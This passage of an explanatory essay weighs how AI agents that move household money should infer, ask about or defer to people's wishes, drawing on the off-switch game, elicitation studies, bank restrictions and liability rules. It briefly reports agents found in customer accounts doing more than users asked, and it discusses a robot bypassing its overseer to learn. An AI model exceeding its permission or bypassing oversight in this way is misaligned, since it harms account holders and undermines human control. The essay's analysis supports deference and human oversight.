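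A modest assumption can make a large difference, at least in simulated grids with 8,000 examples, but one household will never supply that many. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences once the observer allows for false beliefs and biases.

For household money, the safest assumption is that people don't want fees for their own sake. Hardly anyone would object to it, and it rules out the explanation that people incur fees because they like paying them. Rawat and Rust describe a stronger version, in which the observer knows the value of one "anchor" action in every situation and can work out the values of the others. Giving someone an agent that moves money changes their circumstances, and Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly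 after such a change.

An agent can also reasonably treat deliberate transfers as better evidence of purpose than untouched balances, and consider only a short list of familiar constraints, such as an upcoming bill, a buffer or someone else's share. One exception should weaken the evidence for a constraint without ruling it out, since people sometimes take money from their holiday fund in a bad month.

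The agent can also look at decisions where the goal is clear, such as how a household divides repayments between its credit cards. If the household splits them by balance, as the British cardholders studied by Gathergood and colleagues tended to do, it probably doesn't pay much attention to interest rates. The agent might then raise the 0.6 in the savings calculation to 0.8, in which case the untouched savings would lift the estimate only from 30% to 33%. This assumes that people make similar mistakes in both decisions, which is plausible but far from certain.

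Changes in rates can also help the agent distinguish an earmark from inattention. If a household repays a card from savings as soon as its 0% introductory offer ends, it was evidently paying attention, and the money was free to move. If it does nothing, the agent still can't tell which explanation is right. Asking the household directly could help, and Shah and colleagues suggest that their robot might ask Alice when its instructions conflict with what it has inferred. If the household replied that it knew about both rates and had left the savings there on purpose, inattention would no longer be a good explanation.

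The assumption that made the algorithm work in the simulations, that people handle their money almost rationally, would be much harder to defend. The card repayments are evidence against it, and people who manage money badly have the most to gain from an agent. An agent also can't assume that old records describe present limits, because a household may have sold the car.

The records also become less informative once the agent starts to act. If it leaves the "car" savings alone for a year because they might be earmarked, that inactivity reflects its own caution, so it should not later count it as further evidence of what the household wants.

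## The case for asking the person

The household in the example knows what its "car" savings are for. An agent could study two years of the household's transactions and still estimate a 39% chance that the money is earmarked, while one question might reveal the amount and the date in ten seconds. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for asking people what they want or cannot accept.

### When a question is worth asking

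An agent can't ask about every transfer, because each question takes some of the person's attention. Decision theorists compare questions by their value of information, which is how much better the decision would be, on average, with the answer than without it. If every possible answer would lead to the same transfer, the question has no value.

As before, let G be the gain if the money is free to move, H the loss if it isn't, and p the probability that it isn't. Without an answer, the agent can clear the card, which gains (1 − p) × G − p × H on average, or leave the savings alone, which gains nothing. With a truthful yes or no, it clears the card only when the money is free, and gains (1 − p) × G on average. The question is worth the difference between that and the better of the two options without an answer, which works out as

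value of asking = the smaller of p × H and (1 − p) × G

If moving the savings gains $300 when they aren't earmarked and loses $1,200 when they are, asking the person is worth $210 at a 30% chance of an earmark, but only $12 at 1% and $39 at 87%. Asking is worth the most, $240, at the break-even point of 20%. At 50%, the agent is less sure whether the money is earmarked, but asking is worth only $150 because the agent would probably be right to leave the savings alone anyway.

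The agent shouldn't bother the household about the thirteen-day sweep, because no answer could be worth more than the 71 cents at stake. But it could reasonably ask once how much cash to keep in the current account at all times, since the answer would apply to every later sweep.

Asking for the amount and date of any earmark is worth more than asking only whether one exists. If every earmark were like the insurance premium, the agent could still repay $880 of the card debt, for a gain of $176 a year. At a 30% chance of an earmark, that raises the value of asking from $210 to about $263.

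### Three questions about the "car" savings

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What are your 'car' savings for, and when will you need them?" |
| Choice between two transfers | "Should I put all $1,500 of your savings towards the card, which gains you about $300 a year, or put in $750, which gains $150, and leave the rest?" |
| Check on a guess | "You paid a car insurer last July. Will this year's premium come out of these savings?" |

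An open question is the only kind likely to reveal something the agent hasn't thought of, such as a partner who owns half the money. But it also takes the most effort to answer, and the household might give a true but unhelpful reply, such as "the car".

The choice is easier, and it shows the household what caution would cost. If the household remembers the premium, it will probably keep the $750, which is enough to pay the premium. But the agent won't have learned why the household kept the money, and might suggest using the rest on 1 July. A household that has forgotten the premium may see the $300 and agree to clear the card.

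If the agent guesses that the savings have to cover the insurance bill and asks the household to confirm, they can answer in one word, and the question reminds them of the bill. But the agent can ask this only if last year's payment is in the records, and a wrong guess could do harm. If the agent asks whether the savings are a repair fund, the household might say "more or less" and never mention the insurance. A sensible agent would probably start with a guess when the records support one, then ask whether the money has to cover anything else.

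### Teaching language models to ask

Language models made open questions much more practical because software could now write its own questions and interpret the replies. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a framework in which a model asks a user questions in ordinary language to find out what they want. In early tests, this was sometimes more accurate and less work for the user than older methods such as learning from labelled examples. The models chose their questions through simple prompting, and the paper suggested later versions could use explicit measures of uncertainty, as the formula above does.

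Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, described "fake success", in which an agent seems to complete a task but misses what the user intended. A transfer that pays off a credit card but leaves the car uninsured would be an example. Their benchmark, IN3, contains everyday requests, many of them vague. Human annotators listed the details missing from each vague request and rated their importance. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city gets the highest rating and the meaning of "best" gets a lower one. The ratings roughly approximate value of information, since the agent can't search at all without the city.

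Qian and colleagues then trained a small model to ask one question at a time and suggest possible answers. The model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details. It also correctly judged whether a request was vague in more than 85% of cases, but this result is less useful because 95 of the 108 test requests were vague, so a model that labeled every request vague would have scored 88%.

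The training conversations came from two copies of GPT-4, one of which played the user. When a simulated user makes up a city or a star rating, the answer is correct because nobody can contradict it. But the household's premium has a real amount and due date, and the household can get either wrong.

### Language models as financial advisers

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation with real people in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, although the subject was shares, not household cash. They got usable data from 60 of 64 participants. Each participant read a short story about an investor and answered an adviser's questions as that investor. Each story implied three investment preferences, and the researchers counted how many the adviser identified. The advisers were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that today's best models far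 surpass. A human expert did the same task with three participants per story.

The expert identified 85% of the investors' preferences and the models identified 70%. The models were close to the expert for two of the three investors. For the third, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, the expert identified 89% and the models 53%. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

The participants and the model both contributed to the failures. Some participants confused financial terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks. Others gave conflicting answers. One kind of investor wanted shares that rise and fall with the economy, such as those of companies that sell non-essential goods, but also wanted shares that don't. When participants were unsure or contradicted themselves, the model was more likely to record a preference that they hadn't expressed. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest adding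 a way to detect contradictions.

A household might tell an agent to pay off its credit card this month and leave its savings alone, when it has no other money for the card. The agent should point out the conflict and ask which instruction matters more. It should also avoid jargon and ask questions the person can easily answer, such as "Which bills are due in July?" instead of "How much liquidity do you need?"

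In the second part of the study, participants discussed four shares with an adviser and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. Participants averaged 0.11 with an adviser that knew nothing about their investor, and 0.31 with one that used the answers from the first part. The second average was 0.48 when the adviser had identified most of the preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't. These averages imply that elicitation failed for only about seven of the 29 participants, so the size of the harm is very uncertain. But confident advice based on the wrong facts could plausibly be worse than generic advice.

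The participants barely noticed the difference, rating the two advisers about the same on six of seven measures, including trust. When the advisers had different personalities, participants were more willing to use an extroverted one that gave worse guidance. Someone who approves an agent's plan after a friendly conversation may therefore not realize that the agent misunderstood them. An agent could reduce this risk by repeating the facts back before it acts, for example: "I'll repay $880 and keep $620 for the insurance on 9 July."

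### How stored answers go out of date

An agent that remembers answers doesn't have to ask the same question twice. ChatGPT stores such answers as "financial memories". OpenAI's examples include facts that could easily be missing from account records, such as a loan the user still owes their parents, rent they split with a partner, and a car they plan to buy early next year.

Each of these facts can go out of date. The loan shrinks with every repayment, and the user may repay in cash. The rent arrangement may end when the partner moves out. "Early next year" means something different after New Year unless the software also stores the date of the conversation. Even if the software correctly recorded a $620 premium, the household would be $60 short if next year's premium were $680.

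An outdated fact can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose the household repays $880 of its card debt and pays the insurer in July, but the agent still remembers that the household must keep $620 in savings. The agent would rebuild the savings while the household still owed $620 on the card, which would cost the household $124 a year.

Users can view or delete financial memories at any time, but OpenAI's description of the feature doesn't mention an expiry date or regular review. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which covers memory more generally, users can tell ChatGPT that a fact is wrong or outdated. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so someone who deletes a conversation about a loan may wrongly assume that the saved memory of the loan is gone too.

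These controls depend on the user noticing that a fact has changed and remembering that ChatGPT has stored it. A money-moving agent should store each constraint with its amount, its purpose, the date the person mentioned it and the date it should end. It could ask again when the end date passes or when the records no longer fit the constraint, for instance if monthly transfers to the user's parents stop.

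### What people forget to mention

The main difficulty with asking is that people can only report what comes to mind. Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*, followed 187 members of a Canadian credit union for five weeks. Participants predicted their spending for the coming week, then checked their bank accounts a week later and reported what they had spent. In each of the first four weeks, they spent an average of $55 to $106 more than they had predicted. Their predictions for the whole month were $417 (15.5%) too low.

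Howard and colleagues argue that people base their spending predictions on a typical week, and that unusual weeks are more often expensive than cheap. If a household spends $500 in nine weeks out of ten and $1,000 in the tenth, always predicting $500 will be right 90% of the time but still underestimate its spending by $500 over the ten weeks.

A simple prompt removed most of the error in people's spending predictions. Before the final week, half the participants typed three reasons why their spending might differ from a typical week. They predicted spending 37% more than the other group did, and their average error was $7, compared with $80 for the others. In a US national sample, asking for reasons why the week would be *similar* to usual made no significant difference, which suggests that people were already thinking of a typical week.

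The prompt works better for some kinds of spending than others. Howard and colleagues also tested it on 1,738 users of a British budgeting app that recorded their actual spending, asking them for just one reason. Users underestimated their online shopping by 32% without the prompt and overestimated it by 2% with it. For groceries, the error fell only from 22% to 16%, a difference that could easily be chance. Grocery bills vary less, and an unusual week can just as well be a cheap one.

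An earlier paper, *The Exception Is the Rule* (Sussman and Alter, 2012), found a sharper divide. Students expected to spend $39 in a week on exceptional items, such as a replacement for a broken TV, and later reported spending $70. For ordinary items, they predicted $83 and reported $81. Sussman and Alter argue that people treat each exceptional expense as a one-off, so last month's broken TV doesn't lead them to expect this month's wedding present. The grocery results cast doubt on whether people predict ordinary spending so accurately, and the app's records are better evidence than students' recollections.

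Sussman and Alter also tested a reminder. People who first listed the occasions when they had given presents in the past year chose a $37 watch for a friend, while the comparison groups chose watches costing $43 to $44. The experiment didn't test whether the reminder helped people predict their spending, which is what an agent would need.

An agent could instead ask for a list of upcoming expenses. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Bigger Not Better*, found that students who made no list predicted spending $83 in a week and spent $131, while those who first listed their expenses predicted $170 and spent $173. But the students bought only about half of what they had listed. Students who made lists for a single weekend predicted spending $117 and spent $79. A list can give an agent a better estimate of a week's total spending, but the agent shouldn't reserve money for every item on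 it.

A prediction that is right on average is still too low for many people. In the credit union study, 48% of the people who received the prompt spent more than they predicted. An agent deciding how much cash to leave should ask the person for a spending estimate the household is unlikely to exceed, or add a margin itself. The largest underestimates matter most, but the study's main analyses left out anyone who spent at least ten times what they predicted.

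In all of these experiments except the one about watches, participants predicted their spending. None were asked what an existing savings account was for. That question is probably easier to answer, because someone who put money aside for a bill has already thought about the bill. Forgetting a bill is likely to be a bigger problem when an agent asks how much cash is spare.

The value-of-information formula can allow for forgetting. Suppose again that the chance of an earmark is 30%, and that people whose money is free always say so. A quarter of the people with an earmark forget it and also say the money is free. The question is then worth $120 instead of $210:

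0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × 0.25 × $1,200 = $120

Asking is worth $30 if half of the households whose savings are already committed forget to say so. If more than about 58% forget, the agent should leave the savings alone even when the household says the money is free.

The question also has to cover the right period. A question asked on 20 June about the coming week would miss a premium due on 9 July. Because a card repayment is hard to undo, the agent should ask about the whole time the household would need to rebuild its savings. It might ask what could make the next three months more expensive than usual, and give an annual bill as an example.

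## The case for leaving the decision with the person

People forget bills and misunderstand questions, so an agent can ask good questions and still be wrong about what some money is for. The remaining option is deference, in which the agent proposes a transfer and the person decides whether it happens. Deference demands less of the person's memory than an open question does. Someone asked "What are your savings for?" has to think of everything relevant, whereas someone asked "Shall I clear your card with the $1,500 in your 'car' savings?" only has to notice that something is wrong with one plan.

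### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would let people turn it off, and offers a mathematical argument for deference. It models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

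A money-moving agent has much the same options, since it can make a transfer, propose it or drop it. Let U be what the transfer is worth to the person. U is positive if the transfer helps them and negative if it harms them, and dropping the transfer is worth zero. A person who always judges correctly approves the transfer when U is positive and vetoes it when U is negative, so proposing keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Compared with the better of acting and dropping, proposing is worth an extra

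the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

For a transfer that either gains G or loses H, the value of leaving the decision with the person equals the value of asking a question that gets a truthful answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this value is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the transfer could either help or harm. Even an agent that is 99% sure the transfer will help should be willing to wait, because the game has no penalty for waiting.

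Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person's "car" savings are earmarked, and that using them to clear the card gains the person $300 if they aren't and loses $1,200 if they are. If the agent transfers the money without approval, the person gains $150 on average. If the agent proposes the transfer first and the person always judges correctly, the average gain is $270, because the person vetoes the harmful transfers and approves the rest.

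The veto is valuable only because the person's decision depends on U. If the person decided by tossing a coin, proposing the transfer would gain $75, half of what the agent could get by acting. An agent that is certain the transfer will help also has no use for a veto, since a refusal could only make things worse. An agent that follows textbook rules literally has this certainty, because it treats all money as interchangeable and so calculates a sure gain of $300. An agent has reason to defer only if it takes account of constraints it can't see.

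### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that the person is noisily rational and approves a transfer with probability

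P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / t))

This is the formula from inverse reinforcement learning with only two options and t = 1/β, so a larger t means more mistakes. The table applies it to the card repayment, again with a 10% chance of an earmark.

| t | Chance of approving the $300 gain | Chance of approving the $1,200 loss | Average gain from proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | $270 |
| $100 | 95% | Almost 0% | $257 |
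| $500 | 65% | 8% | $164 |
| $1,000 | 57% | 23% | $127 |
| Infinite | 50% | 50% | $75 |

Acting without approval gains $150, so proposing is better in the first three rows and worse in the last two. Most of the loss comes from people refusing good transfers. At t = $1,000, wrong refusals cost about $115 on average and wrong approvals about $28.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for the case where the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

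Extra value of proposing = σ² × r − |μ| × P(C)

C is the event that the person overrides what the agent would have done alone, and r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overrides were random. The first term is what it gains because they aren't random, and that gain is large when the agent is very uncertain and the person's answers closely track the value of the transfer. If people are no more likely to approve good transfers than bad ones, r is zero and proposing a transfer can't do better than acting on the agent's own best guess.

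This model of error probably overestimates how well people catch large losses. It assumes they rarely approve one because large losses are easy to notice, but a household that has forgotten its insurance premium sees a $300 gain, not a $1,200 loss, and will approve the transfer with confidence. The British cardholders who split repayments by balance are further evidence, since they misdirected about the same share of their money however much was at stake.

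An agent can also be too unsure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced what it achieved, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a very certain robot has less reason to let an irrational person stop it, while a very uncertain one is too inefficient to be useful.

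In the game, the robot learns what the person wants only from the person's decision. An agent that handles money can also read account records and remember earlier answers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might bypass the person while it learns more. This is a reason for the developer or the bank, rather than the agent, to decide which transfers need approval.

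### Act, ask or leave alone

The game leaves out the cost of interrupting someone. Let c be that cost in dollars, and let e be the chance that the person approves a harmful transfer anyway. With G, H and p as before, the three options are worth

- acting: (1 − p) × G − p × H
- leaving the money alone: 0
- asking for approval: (1 − p) × G − c − e × p × H

Asking the person is better than acting without asking when c, the loss from interrupting them, is less than (1 − e) × p × H, the average loss that their veto prevents. Here p is the chance that the transfer is harmful, H is the loss it would cause, and e is the chance that the person approves a harmful transfer by mistake. Asking is better than leaving the money alone only if the gains from harmless transfers exceed the losses from interruptions and wrong approvals.

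The $500 sweep gains only 71 cents, so a request that takes $1 worth of the household's time and attention is never worth making. The agent should make the sweep only if the chance of a $35 overdraft fee is below about 2%, the break-even point, and otherwise leave the cash where it is.

The card is different. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to clear it now or wait a month. Clearing it now gains $25 in interest if the savings are free. Assume that it loses $250 if they aren't, perhaps because the household has to borrow elsewhere to pay its insurer, and that the chance of this is 20%. Acting then loses $30 on average:

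0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $250 = −$30

A request that costs $1 is worth $19 − $50 × e, so asking gains as long as e is below 38%.

| Chance that the household approves a harmful transfer | Average value of asking |
|---|---|
| 0% | $19.00 |
| 10% | $14.00 |
| 25% | $6.50 |
| 38% | $0.00 |
| 50% | −$6.00 |

If e is 10%, the agent should act without asking only when the chance of an earmark is below about 0.4%, drop the idea when the chance is above 48%, and ask when it is in between. For a transfer that is costly to get wrong and hard to undo, this middle range is wide and covers most cases where an agent reading account records would be unsure.

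The 38% limit assumes the household approves every harmless transfer. If the household refuses or ignores half of them, the limit falls to 18%. People who get many similar requests may also approve them without reading them, which would raise e.

### Approvals, limits, delays and reversals

In ChatGPT Wallet, as Steele describes it, the user checks every purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan, which is the simplest form of deference. Scalable Capital, a German bank, applies the same idea to investing. In August 2026 it let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to plan and place trades, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

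A fingerprint shows that the right person approved a purchase, but not that they thought about the insurance bill. The items and the total are usually enough to judge a purchase, but a transfer between a person's own accounts can look harmless until they see the balance it leaves. The household needs to see more than "Pay $1,500 to your card and save $300 a year". A better request would add that the household's savings will fall to zero, that it paid a car insurer last July, and that it may not be able to get the money back. The household would then see the likely objection while it can still refuse, which should lower e.

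An agent can act alone within standing limits the person sets. Fortune (2026) reported in July that PayBox, a wallet for AI agents from the crypto payments company MoonPay, lets users restrict purchases to those under $100 or require notice before every purchase. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits users set, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

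A cap on each payment does little to protect earmarked money, since an agent could spend the whole $620 premium in seven payments under $100. A minimum balance is better suited to unstated constraints, but the right minimum changes from day to day. On the evening of 20 June, the household in the example needs $1,760 in its current account to cover rent and twelve days of spending before payday. Only $140 of its $1,900 is spare, and sweeping it would earn 20 cents. Just after paying rent on 1 July, the household needs only $60. A fixed minimum of $1,760 would be far too high for most of the month, but a minimum of $500 would have allowed the sweep that caused the overdraft.

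Setting a limit does let the person answer once for many transfers. Twelve sweeps a year like the one in the example earn $8.52, so the household might reasonably spend a minute setting a rule such as "always keep enough for rent and two weeks' spending".

An agent could also announce a transfer and make it a few days later unless the person objects. Waiting three days to pay off the card costs only about $2.47 in interest and gives the household time to remember the premium. But the agent has to treat silence as consent, even though it may only mean that nobody read the message.

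Suppose half of households ignore messages and the rest always answer correctly. With the card figures above and a 20% chance of an earmark, treating silence as a yes loses $6 on average, while treating it as a no gains $9. With a 5% chance of an earmark, treating silence as a yes gains $16.50 and treating it as a no gains about $10.90. When a household doesn't answer, the agent can only act or leave the money alone, so silence should count as a yes only if acting without asking would have been worthwhile. With these figures, that means the chance of an earmark must be below about 9%.

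The agent can also favour transfers that the person can undo, such as Bud's transfers between a customer's own accounts. If a household notices and reverses half the bad sweeps before the rent goes out, the average loss from a bad sweep falls from $35 to $17.50, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to nearly 4%. But once a transfer has caused an overdraft, as some transfers by the US savings app Hello Digit did, moving the money back doesn't refund the fee.

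A card repayment is harder to reverse, but the agent can make it in stages. It could repay $300 from the "car" savings, tell the household, and wait a week before repaying the other $1,200. The delay would cost about $4.60. If the household objected, it would still have $1,200 in savings, more than enough for the premium.

### Four banks refuse outside agents

In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents can't move their customers' money, PYMNTS reports. Authorised connections can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week.

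JPMorgan and Citi mainly cite security. Jamie Dimon told investors that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Hong. JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with a customer's bank credentials but supports data sharing through approved providers. Citi says it aims to protect customers' accounts and information. Bank of America is more concerned with liability. Albu reports that it will keep its restrictions while it works out who is responsible for payments AI authorises. It also believes a human should approve money leaving an account, and it wants customers to be able to trace any funds an agent has moved.

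The security concern has some basis. Axios reported in October that banks had found agents inside customer accounts, some of them doing more than their users had asked. But Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that nobody had verified the most alarming claims by the end of the month. Beliūnas also adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the list of institutions with restrictions.

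The banks also have a commercial reason for the restrictions. They profit from idle deposits, and US lenders have told regulators that agents could move that money into products that pay more. The risks may still be real, since regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

Only Bank of America's requirement for human approval is deference in the sense used here. A complete ban leaves customers to carry out the decision as well as make it, and many of the people with the most to gain won't get round to it. The banks' reasons also have little to do with unstated constraints. A bank can fully verify its own sweeping software and still not know that a customer's savings are for car insurance.

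Meta and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, are developing a protocol called Poppy for how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. Technical standards like this could make access by outside agents more secure and help prove that the customer consented, though the customer would still have to know what they were consenting to.

### Who bears the loss

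If the agent pays off the card and the household then can't pay its insurer, the household will probably have to bear the loss, because there was no theft and the bank processed the payment correctly.

In the US, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits customers' losses from transfers they didn't authorise, but not from those they did. The limit is low if they report the problem quickly. To count as unauthorised, a transfer must also bring the customer no benefit. Since the $1,500 went towards the household's own debt, the household might struggle to get a refund even if the agent had acted without permission.

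Several banks changed their terms in November 2026 to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Citi now treats everything an agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). Unless the law provides otherwise, the customer is responsible even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its permission, or if a hacker steals the login from the agent. Citi accepts no duty to check that an agent's actions match what the customer asked for. PNC and Citizens have taken similar positions. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo did the same from 24 November, making customers responsible even for transactions they didn't want or intend.

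These terms may not all survive a legal challenge. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official reading of Regulation E, a customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person's transfers. Song notes that the bureau's examples are people, such as relatives and co-workers, and no court or regulator appears to have tested whether the rule extends to AI agents. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who use agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

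Consent also matters in UK law. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, but not one that they did. UK banks must also reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Neither rule would help a household that approved the repayment of its own card. If the agent had exceeded its permission, the household could argue that it never consented to the payment, and the result would probably depend on what the household had agreed to when it connected the agent.

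Purchases have somewhat better protection. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes. But these mainly cover problems with a purchase, such as goods that never arrive, and wouldn't cover a customer who later remembers that the money was meant for something else.

Banks also find it hard to tell whether a shopping agent obeyed its user, because they may see what it spent but not what the user authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). An agent could keep a record of each proposal and the person's reply to help settle disputes about whether it went too far.

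The law gives some support to deference, since whoever bears the loss has a good claim to make the decision. But if tapping "approve" legally moves the loss to the customer, a company can protect itself with an approval screen that nobody reads. A company that had to pay for some harmful transfers, even approved ones, would have more reason to ask clear questions about the right things.

### The cost of asking every time

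One objection to deference is that people use agents to avoid managing every transfer themselves, and approvals could quickly use up that benefit. If the attention each approval requires is worth $1, an agent that asks every other day takes up about $182 worth of the customer's attention a year, more than the $157 the median middle earner gained in Bud's simulation.

Visa, like OpenAI, expects people to delegate more over time. It expects them to approve most agent purchases at first, then grow more comfortable with repeated use, according to Fortune (2026). For now, consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, according to research published by PYMNTS.

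A record of approvals is a reasonable basis for giving the agent more freedom, but only for the same kind of transfer. A thousand approved grocery orders are almost no evidence of whether the "car" savings are spare. Even for one kind of transfer, the evidence builds slowly. If n independent transfers cause no problems, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the chance of a problem is below 3/n. The $500 sweep needs that chance to be below 2%, which would take about 150 sweeps with no problems, or more than twelve years at one a month. The agent couldn't wait that long for enough approvals from one household, so it would have to learn from other households or predict the rent directly.

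A better answer to the objection is for the agent to ask rarely, and only about the decisions that matter most. Judging by the calculation above, it could make small, reversible transfers on its own if they leave a minimum balance that changes with upcoming bills, but it would need approval before emptying a savings account or making a payment the person can't undo. The household in the example would then get perhaps two or three requests a year, which would be easier to take seriously than one every other day. Someone who never answers would still go on paying card interest.

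Nobody has established how much approval works best for households with little money to spare. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, began an initiative on personal financial agents in May 2026, and one of its main questions is how firms should balance automation with human oversight of important decisions. FinRegLab (2026) plans to develop measures of agents' performance and long-run effects on users, especially people on low and moderate incomes. It will also study how design affects people who could benefit from such tools but are less likely to use them. Its advisory board includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and JPMorgan. Two of the project's backers, JPMorgan and the Capital One Foundation, have a direct interest in how much freedom agents get.

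## Are separate pots of money mistakes or constraints?

The four approaches first disagree about whether people keep money in separate pots by mistake or on purpose. A pot can also cost more than it should and still be useful, and evidence from real accounts suggests this is common.

### Thaler's two readings

The economist Richard Thaler, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2017, developed the theory of mental accounting. In a column on saving for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he challenged the standard life-cycle model's assumption that all money is interchangeable. In that model, people decide what to spend based on their total wealth, so $1,000 has the same effect on their spending whether it arrives as salary, a tax refund or a rise in the value of a pension. Thaler argued that people routinely violate this assumption, and that dropping it explains many oddities in how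 they save.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes mental accounts both as a way to simplify decisions that are too complicated to make from scratch and as a source of poor decisions. Someone who budgets $200 a month for eating out can decide about tonight's dinner by checking how much is left. The same person makes a mistake by paying card interest while their clothing budget holds $150 they don't expect to need.

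The other reading is that separate pots help people control their spending. Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a "planner", who cares about the future, and a series of "doers", who want to spend now. The planner puts money in a pot that feels off limits so that the doers will leave it alone. The lost interest is then the price of keeping that money unspent.

These readings differ on what happens after the money moves. The estimate that the household gains $300 by clearing its card is based on the household spending the same amount next year with or without the "car" savings. If those savings were holding its spending down, the estimate is wrong.

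### How people spend food benefits

Food benefits in the US provide good evidence that labels change behaviour. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households a monthly sum that they can spend only on eligible food. Most recipients would spend more than that on food anyway, so the restriction shouldn't affect them. A household that normally spends $300 a month on groceries and receives $200 in benefits can put the benefits towards its groceries and spend the $200 in cash it saves on anything.

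Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested this with more than six years of purchase records from a US grocery chain. They looked at how households' spending changed when they joined SNAP, when they left at the end of a fixed eligibility period, and when changes in the law raised everyone's benefits. For comparison, they estimated how food spending responds to extra cash, partly by using changes in petrol prices, which leave drivers with more or less money for everything else.

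Each extra dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by at most 10 cents. The gap remained among households whose benefits were smaller than their usual food bill, even though benefits and cash should be equivalent for them.

An agent that treated all money as interchangeable would therefore overestimate how much cash a household can spare. If the household treated $200 in benefits like cash, it would spend at most $20 more on food, freeing at least $180 of its own money for its card. By Hastings and Shapiro's estimates, food spending rises by $100 to $120, freeing only $80 to $100. An agent that moved $180 would leave the household short by roughly a week's groceries.

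The study doesn't settle whether these households are making a mistake. Some may want to eat better and use the benefits as a reason to do it, while others may just follow the label on the card.

### Co-holding in Iceland, day by day

Holding debt and savings at the same time, or co-holding, is a sharper test because the person pays for it in interest. Surveys find that 25% to 30% of US households have both card debt and low-interest savings, but a survey can't show whether they had both for a week or for years. *The Coholding Puzzle* (Gathergood and Olafsson, 2024) uses daily records for 11,551 users of an Icelandic app that shows all of a person's accounts together. Icelanders mostly borrow by overdraft. From September 2014 to January 2017, the period studied, overdrafts cost about 13% a year and deposits paid almost nothing.

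Gathergood and Olafsson report that people co-held on about 15% of days. Their table of balances implies nearly 19%, and the lower figure seems to come from double-counting the days when someone had neither savings nor an overdraft. The median spell of co-holding lasted nine or ten days, and only 11% lasted more than 40. Six in ten people never co-held, while about 6% did so on at least half of all days.

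Co-holding also cost most people little. Among people who ever co-held, the average cost was about $47 a year and the median about $12, though one in twenty paid more than $208. On more than half of the co-holding days, the person had an overdraft worth over a month's spending and only enough cash to cover ten days or less. That cash looks like grocery money, and an agent would save the person very little by moving it. For example, using $1,000 to reduce a 13% overdraft for ten days saves $3.56.

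Gathergood and Olafsson first tested whether spells began when shocks such as job loss or illness distracted people from their accounts. Spells were no more likely to begin in a month when someone claimed unemployment benefit or tripled their health spending, and they were slightly less likely to begin when income fell by a quarter or more. Co-holders also resembled everyone else in age, sex and income, whereas people who are slow to refinance a mortgage tend to be older, poorer and less educated.

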